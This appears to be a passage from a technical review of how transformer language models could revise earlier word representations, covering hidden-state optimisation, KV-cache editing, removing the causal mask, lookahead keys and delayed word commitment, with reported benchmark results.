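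Comparing a probe's scores on the two copies could be misleading. Marks and Tegmark found that a statement's truth can correlate strongly with the probability a model assigns it, and almost every word in a second copy is highly probable because the model has just seen it. A probe that partly responds to probability might therefore score the second copy as more truthful, whether or not it is true. Probes trained on single statements may also behave unpredictably on repeated ones.

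A better comparison would be the one suggested earlier for restated claims, between two prompts that differ only in whether the later sentence withdraws or confirms the claim. Both prompts contain the same amount of repetition, so the general effects of repetition should largely cancel out. Testing whether the model uses any difference between the second copies would take a further step, such as patching the second-copy vectors from one prompt into the other and asking the model about the claim.

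## Changing stored states or the attention mask without retraining

Repeating a text gives the model new vectors for every word but leaves the first copy's vectors unchanged. Changing those requires editing them after the model computes them, or having the model compute them under a different attention rule. Some methods do this to an already trained model without further training. Others add a small trained component or train the model to work in a new way. Only the methods that need no training show what an existing model can already do.

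### Adjusting stored states to fit the text

Hidden-State Optimization (HSO), which Yoshida and Gimpel introduced in *Reconsidering the Past* (2021), needs no training. Their example is "The old man the boat", where "man" turns out to be a verb, which the vector at "man" can't reflect. HSO uses the words that follow to adjust that vector:

1. The model reads a short stretch of text, 25 tokens in the main experiments, and predicts each next token as usual.
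2. A program scores these predictions against the actual text. The score for each token is its negative log-likelihood, so lower is better.
3. The program computes the gradient of the total score with respect to the stored states. This shows how a small change to each stored number would affect the score.
4. It moves the stored states a small step in the direction that lowers the score. The model's weights stay the same.
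5. The model reads the next stretch, attending to the altered states.

The update rule is:

h̃ = h − ηg

Here h is the stored states at every layer for the text so far, g is the gradient and η is the step size. (In practice, an optimiser called Adam adjusts each step using a running average of earlier gradients, and in GPT-2 the program edits the keys and values directly.)

Suppose a single stored number h gives the actual next word a probability of σ(h), where σ is the logistic function. At h = 0 the probability is 0.5, and the gradient of the score is σ(h) − 1 = −0.5. With a step size of 1, h becomes 0.5, and the same word would now get a probability of 0.62. HSO still reports the score for the original probability of 0.5, so the update can improve only the scores of later predictions.

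The causal mask doesn't prevent this, because the prediction after "the" used the key and value at "man", and the gradient can flow back through the same connection. This is in-place revision, since the state at "man" changes in response to later words. But an outside program makes the change, which wouldn't happen in the model's ordinary operation.

Yoshida and Gimpel tested HSO on GPT-2 and on Transformer-XL, an older model that carries stored states over from one stretch of text to the next. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average score per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. The test results were:

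| Model | Text | Without HSO | With HSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) | 22.4 | 21.7 |
| Transformer-XL | PG-19 (books) | 164.2 | 145.7 |
| GPT-2, 345 million parameters | WikiText-103 | 20.7 | 20.3 |
| GPT-2, 345 million parameters | PG-19 | 26.5 | 26.5 |

The only large gain came when Transformer-XL, trained on WikiText-103, was tested on books. HSO may therefore be adapting the model to an unfamiliar kind of text rather than correcting its interpretation of particular words. The comparison is also slightly uneven because Transformer-XL was unstable on books and the version without HSO had to reset its stored states periodically.

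Another result suggests that revising old states isn't the main source of the benefit. On the PG-19 validation texts, HSO lowered GPT-2's perplexity from 26.7 to 25.1 when it updated all the stored states, and to 23.6 when it updated only those of the latest 25 tokens. Early experiments on WikiText-103 didn't show this difference.

Yoshida and Gimpel also tested HSO on classification, using a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 that read a few labelled examples before labelling a new one. With eight examples, HSO raised accuracy from 58.4% to 70.2% on labelling film reviews as positive or negative. On sorting news stories into four topics, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.5% with eight examples but fell slightly, from 77.8% to 77.2%, with four. They report no test on sentences like "The old man the boat", so it is unknown whether HSO would move "man" towards the verb reading.

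These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. *Making the Most of your Model* (Yoshida, 2023), a doctoral thesis, presents HSO as a technique for any transformer decoder, but there seems to be no published test on a current large model. A truth probe trained on ordinary states might also give wrong results on states edited by HSO, because the model would not compute those states from any text.

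### Editing part of the cache

More recent methods edit the stored keys and values of one chosen passage. The difficulty, as *KVEraser* (2026) explains, is that a passage influences the stored states of every later token. Suppose an assistant retrieves the statement "The bank is open", writes three paragraphs based on it, and then receives a correction. Deleting the statement's keys and values leaves its influence in the stored states of those paragraphs. Removing that influence exactly requires recomputing everything after the statement. Ding's experiments with corrected dates showed that the remaining influence can affect the model's answer.

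KVEraser avoids most of the recomputation by replacing the passage's stored states with learned "steering states" and reusing the rest of the cache. It worked almost perfectly in controlled tests but fell short of full recomputation when the model answered questions about long documents or chose between tools. The later states still reflect the erased passage, so KVEraser is designed to make the model behave as if the passage were absent rather than to reproduce the states that full recomputation would give. Something else has to find the passage first, so the correction comes from outside the model. The tests covered one continuous passage at a time, in contexts of up to 32,000 tokens.

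A simpler edit changes only the positions of stored tokens. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Code LLM Edit Itself When You Edit the Code*, consider a programmer who changes an earlier line while an assistant is suggesting code. If the change adds n tokens, everything after it moves n places, but the stored keys still encode the old positions. Many models encode position by rotating each key through an angle that depends on where it is. With Rₘ for the rotation at position m, the correction is:

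Rₘ₊ₙ k = Rₙ (Rₘ k)

Rotating the stored key further gives it the right position without running the model again. He and Zhang report that this cut computation by more than 85% compared with recomputing the cache, with similar performance. However, the method corrects only the position of the later code, so its keys and values still reflect the old line's content.

HEdit, from *Correcting in Hindsight* (ICML 2026), comes closer to letting a model correct itself. It targets long chains of reasoning, where a small early mistake, such as miscopying a number, can spoil every later step. HEdit monitors the model's internal states for signs of confusion or contradiction as it reasons. When it finds them, it identifies the earlier step where the problem began, slightly changes the keys and values stored there, and has the model resume from that point. This improved accuracy on difficult maths benchmarks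 by 2% to more than 10%, depending on the model.

HEdit adds a component that increases the model's size by less than 0.5%. This component presumably has to learn to detect problems and correct them, so HEdit probably isn't training-free, even if the original weights stay fixed. The model's own states trigger the correction, but a component that standard models lack carries it out.

Resuming from the corrected step could also avoid stale later states, provided that the model discards the old continuation and writes a new one. Some of the improvement might then come from the second attempt rather than the edit. Retrying from the same step without an edit would be a useful comparison.

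### Removing the mask from a finished model

Another option is to remove the causal mask instead of editing the stored states, so that every position can attend to every other. This requires a small code change and no training. In "The bank was steep", the vector at "bank" then depends on "steep", as it would in BERT.

During training, queries never attended to the keys of later words. Allowing this without retraining gives each layer inputs unlike those it trained on, and the mismatch grows from one layer to the next.

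BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2024), in *LLM2Vec*, measured the damage using text embeddings. The table gives average scores on the 56 datasets of MTEB:

| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Causal mask | 43.98 | 42.46 |
| Causal mask, text repeated | 45.32 | 50.26 |
| No mask, no training | 30.56 | 46.86 |
| No mask, short training | 48.84 | 49.43 |

(The ways of averaging the token vectors differ slightly between rows, because the researchers chose the best one for each method.)

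Removing the mask lowered Llama-3-8B's score by almost a third. Two other Llama-based models, tested on fewer tasks, also got worse. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the token vectors to label parts of speech, names and short phrases. In most cases, removing the mask made these classifiers much less accurate.

Mistral-7B was the exception, as removing the mask without any training raised its MTEB score and made the classifier for names slightly more accurate. To find out why, BehnamGhader and colleagues ran a paragraph from Wikipedia through each model with and without the mask and compared the vectors at every layer. The two sets of vectors pointed in very different directions in the Llama-based models but stayed very similar throughout Mistral. Other texts and other versions of Mistral gave the same result.

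The researchers speculate that Mistral's original training included some bidirectional attention, perhaps over the first part of each text. That would explain the result, but they had no direct evidence of how Mistral was trained. The vectors could also be similar because later words have little effect on them, even with the mask removed. Still, on Springer and colleagues' sets of texts with identical openings, the mask-free Mistral's vectors for the opening were more alike when the endings had similar meanings. Later words therefore did change the vectors of earlier ones in a useful way without extra training, though there were only 35 of these sets.

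When someone removes the causal mask, the model's own attention carries information from later tokens back to earlier ones. Without retraining, this makes the representations worse in most existing models. Repeating the text scored higher than untrained mask removal in both columns of the table, but it makes the input longer. Removing the mask is also impractical for generating text because it prevents the use of the KV cache.

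### Why some researchers train afterwards and others keep the mask

Brief training repairs most of the damage from removing the causal mask. BehnamGhader and colleagues hid some of the words in Wikipedia texts and trained the models to recover them from the words on both sides. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights while the original ones stay fixed. A thousand steps, which took about 100 minutes on one graphics processor for the larger models, raised the score of the mask-free Llama-3-8B from 30.56 to 48.84. So little training on familiar text more likely taught the model to use information from later positions than taught it much about the world.

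*NV-Embed* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2024) skips this separate stage. It removes the mask from Mistral-7B and goes straight to contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart. The model adapts to the missing mask while it learns to produce embeddings. The best version scored 72.31 on MTEB, compared with 71.61 for the same design with the causal mask. Removing the mask helped in all the paper's comparisons, but after so much training the gain was usually less than one point. Mistral-7B was also the one model already known to tolerate the change.

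In *Causal2Vec*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) gave several models contrastive training with and without the causal mask. On 30 MTEB datasets, most of the models did worse without it, and Mistral-7B was again the exception. Lin and colleagues argue that removing the mask conflicts with what a model learned in its original training. BehnamGhader and colleagues, however, got better results without the mask from all four of their models when they included the stage with hidden words. The benefit of removing the mask may therefore depend on giving the model time to adjust before the main training.

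Lin and colleagues keep the mask and put information about the whole text at the beginning. A small bidirectional encoder with 110 million parameters reads the text and condenses it into one vector. A trained layer converts this vector into the format of a word embedding, and the language model receives it as an extra token before the text. Every word can then attend to a summary of what follows:

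| | What "bank" can draw on in "The bank was steep" |
|---|---|
| Ordinary causal model | The, bank |
| Causal model with the mask removed | The, bank, was, steep |
| Causal2Vec | a summary of all four words, The, bank |

With Llama-2-7B and the same kind of contrastive training, Causal2Vec scored 64.94 on MTEB, compared with 64.14 for the mask-free model that had trained on hidden words. Causal2Vec trains the conversion layer and LoRA weights in the language model. For the smaller models, it also trains LoRA weights in the encoder.

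This design doesn't revise earlier vectors. The vector at "bank" reflects "steep" because another network processed the whole sentence first, and the vector can't reflect any text added after that. Each position still depends only on what comes before it, which here includes the summary.

### A model that updates its own keys

The methods described so far start from a model trained with fixed states. In *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2025) train a model from scratch to update stored information as it processes text. Their design, CASTLE, also predicts text from left to right, and they too motivate it with the sentence "the old man the boat".

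In CASTLE, every token has an ordinary key, which stays fixed, and a "lookahead key", which changes. The lookahead key of token s starts at zero. When a new token t arrives, the model adds a contribution from it:

u(s, t) = u(s, t−1) + σ(q_s · k_t / √d) v_t

Here u is the lookahead key and d is its length. The vectors q, k and v come from learned matrices used only for this update. The logistic function σ gives a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of v_t to add. Song and colleagues chose it over softmax because softmax weights sum to one, which would force every key to take in information from later tokens even when none of it was relevant.

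When a position gathers information, its query produces a score c from each ordinary key and a score ℓ from each lookahead key. The model combines them before the usual softmax:

score = c − SiLU(ℓ), where SiLU(ℓ) = ℓ σ(ℓ)

Suppose the model has just processed "steep" and its attention is divided between "bank" and "steep" itself. Both have an ordinary score of 1, so each would normally get half of the attention. The lookahead key at "steep" is still zero, but the one at "bank" now includes a contribution from "steep". If that key gives ℓ = 2, subtracting SiLU(2), about 1.76, lowers the score for "bank" to −0.76, and its share of the attention falls from 0.5 to 0.15.

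SiLU in this formula never falls below about −0.28, so a lookahead key can multiply a token's weight before normalisation by at most about 1.3, but it can reduce that weight almost to zero. Song and colleagues suggest that it works as a gate, reducing the weight of old tokens that have become noise as the text continues. A model could use this to rely less on a misleading early word.

Prediction stays left to right because, when the model predicts token t+1, each lookahead key includes information only up to token t. The hidden states also still follow the rule from the earlier proof. The vector at "bank" depends only on "The bank", because no key contained anything later when the model computed it. Later tokens change only a separate entry in the cache. A probe on the hidden state at "bank" would therefore give the same score before and after "steep", although later positions now attend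 to "bank" differently.

The values don't change either, so a later position that attends to "bank" receives the same information as before. Song and colleagues think updating values might help too, but leave an efficient method for future work. They see no point in updating old queries, because the model uses each query only once but reuses each key for every later token.

Training is harder than with fixed keys, because the model learns from all positions in a passage at once and each position needs its own version of every earlier key. Computing these versions separately would take time that grows with the cube of the passage's length. Song and colleagues rearrange the calculation so that the time grows with the square, as in ordinary attention. During generation, the cache holds four vectors per token for each head instead of two.

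The experiments used models with 160 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 50 billion tokens. CASTLE lowered perplexity on new text from 11.31 to 10.92 in the largest model, but only from 16.41 to 16.32 in the smallest. The largest model's average accuracy across eight benchmarks rose from 50.3% to 50.7% without examples in the prompt, and from 50.0% to 51.8% with five. These are modest gains in small models, and the paper doesn't test garden-path sentences or corrections. A variant in which each lookahead key took in only a limited number of the tokens that followed did just as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from text soon after the word.

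Of these methods, CASTLE is the clearest case of a model revising stored information by itself. It does this for every token as a normal part of processing text, with no outside program or error signal. But this isn't evidence that existing models can do the same, because they have no lookahead keys.

### Settling on words late

A model could also avoid the need for revision by waiting before it commits to a word. Naparstek (2026), in *Projected Autoregression*, does this for text the model is writing. Instead of choosing the next token straight away, the model predicts a vector. It keeps the newest vectors, 16 in the main experiments, in an undecided "liquid tail". At each step, it makes a new prediction ẑ for every position in the tail and moves the current vector z̃ part of the way towards it:

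z̃ ← z̃ + η(ẑ − z̃)

When a vector reaches the front of the tail, the model replaces it with the closest word embedding, and that word doesn't change afterward.

Suppose two words have the embeddings 1 and −1, and an undecided vector is at 0.2, closer to the first word. If the new prediction is −1 and η is 0.5, the vector moves halfway to the prediction, to −0.4. It is now closer to the second word, and the model has not yet output either one.

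The network still has a causal mask, so later words don't correct earlier ones. A word that is not yet final can change because the words before it have become final, or because the repeated steps have brought it closer to its prediction. Once "bank" is final, a later "steep" has no effect on it.

Naparstek added the method to a 3-billion-parameter Granite model using LoRA. With the tail, the model's text contained almost no repetition and used more varied words than text from a version of Granite that chose tokens in the usual way. Most of this difference was already present when the model committed to each word immediately. Immediate commitment scored 0.888 for varied vocabulary and the 16-token delay scored 0.911, compared with 0.873 for ordinary generation with a penalty on repeated words. On MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human writing, ordinary generation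 with that penalty scored 0.953 and the new method scored 0.849. The new method's text was also less relevant to the prompts, and the test used only 50 of them.
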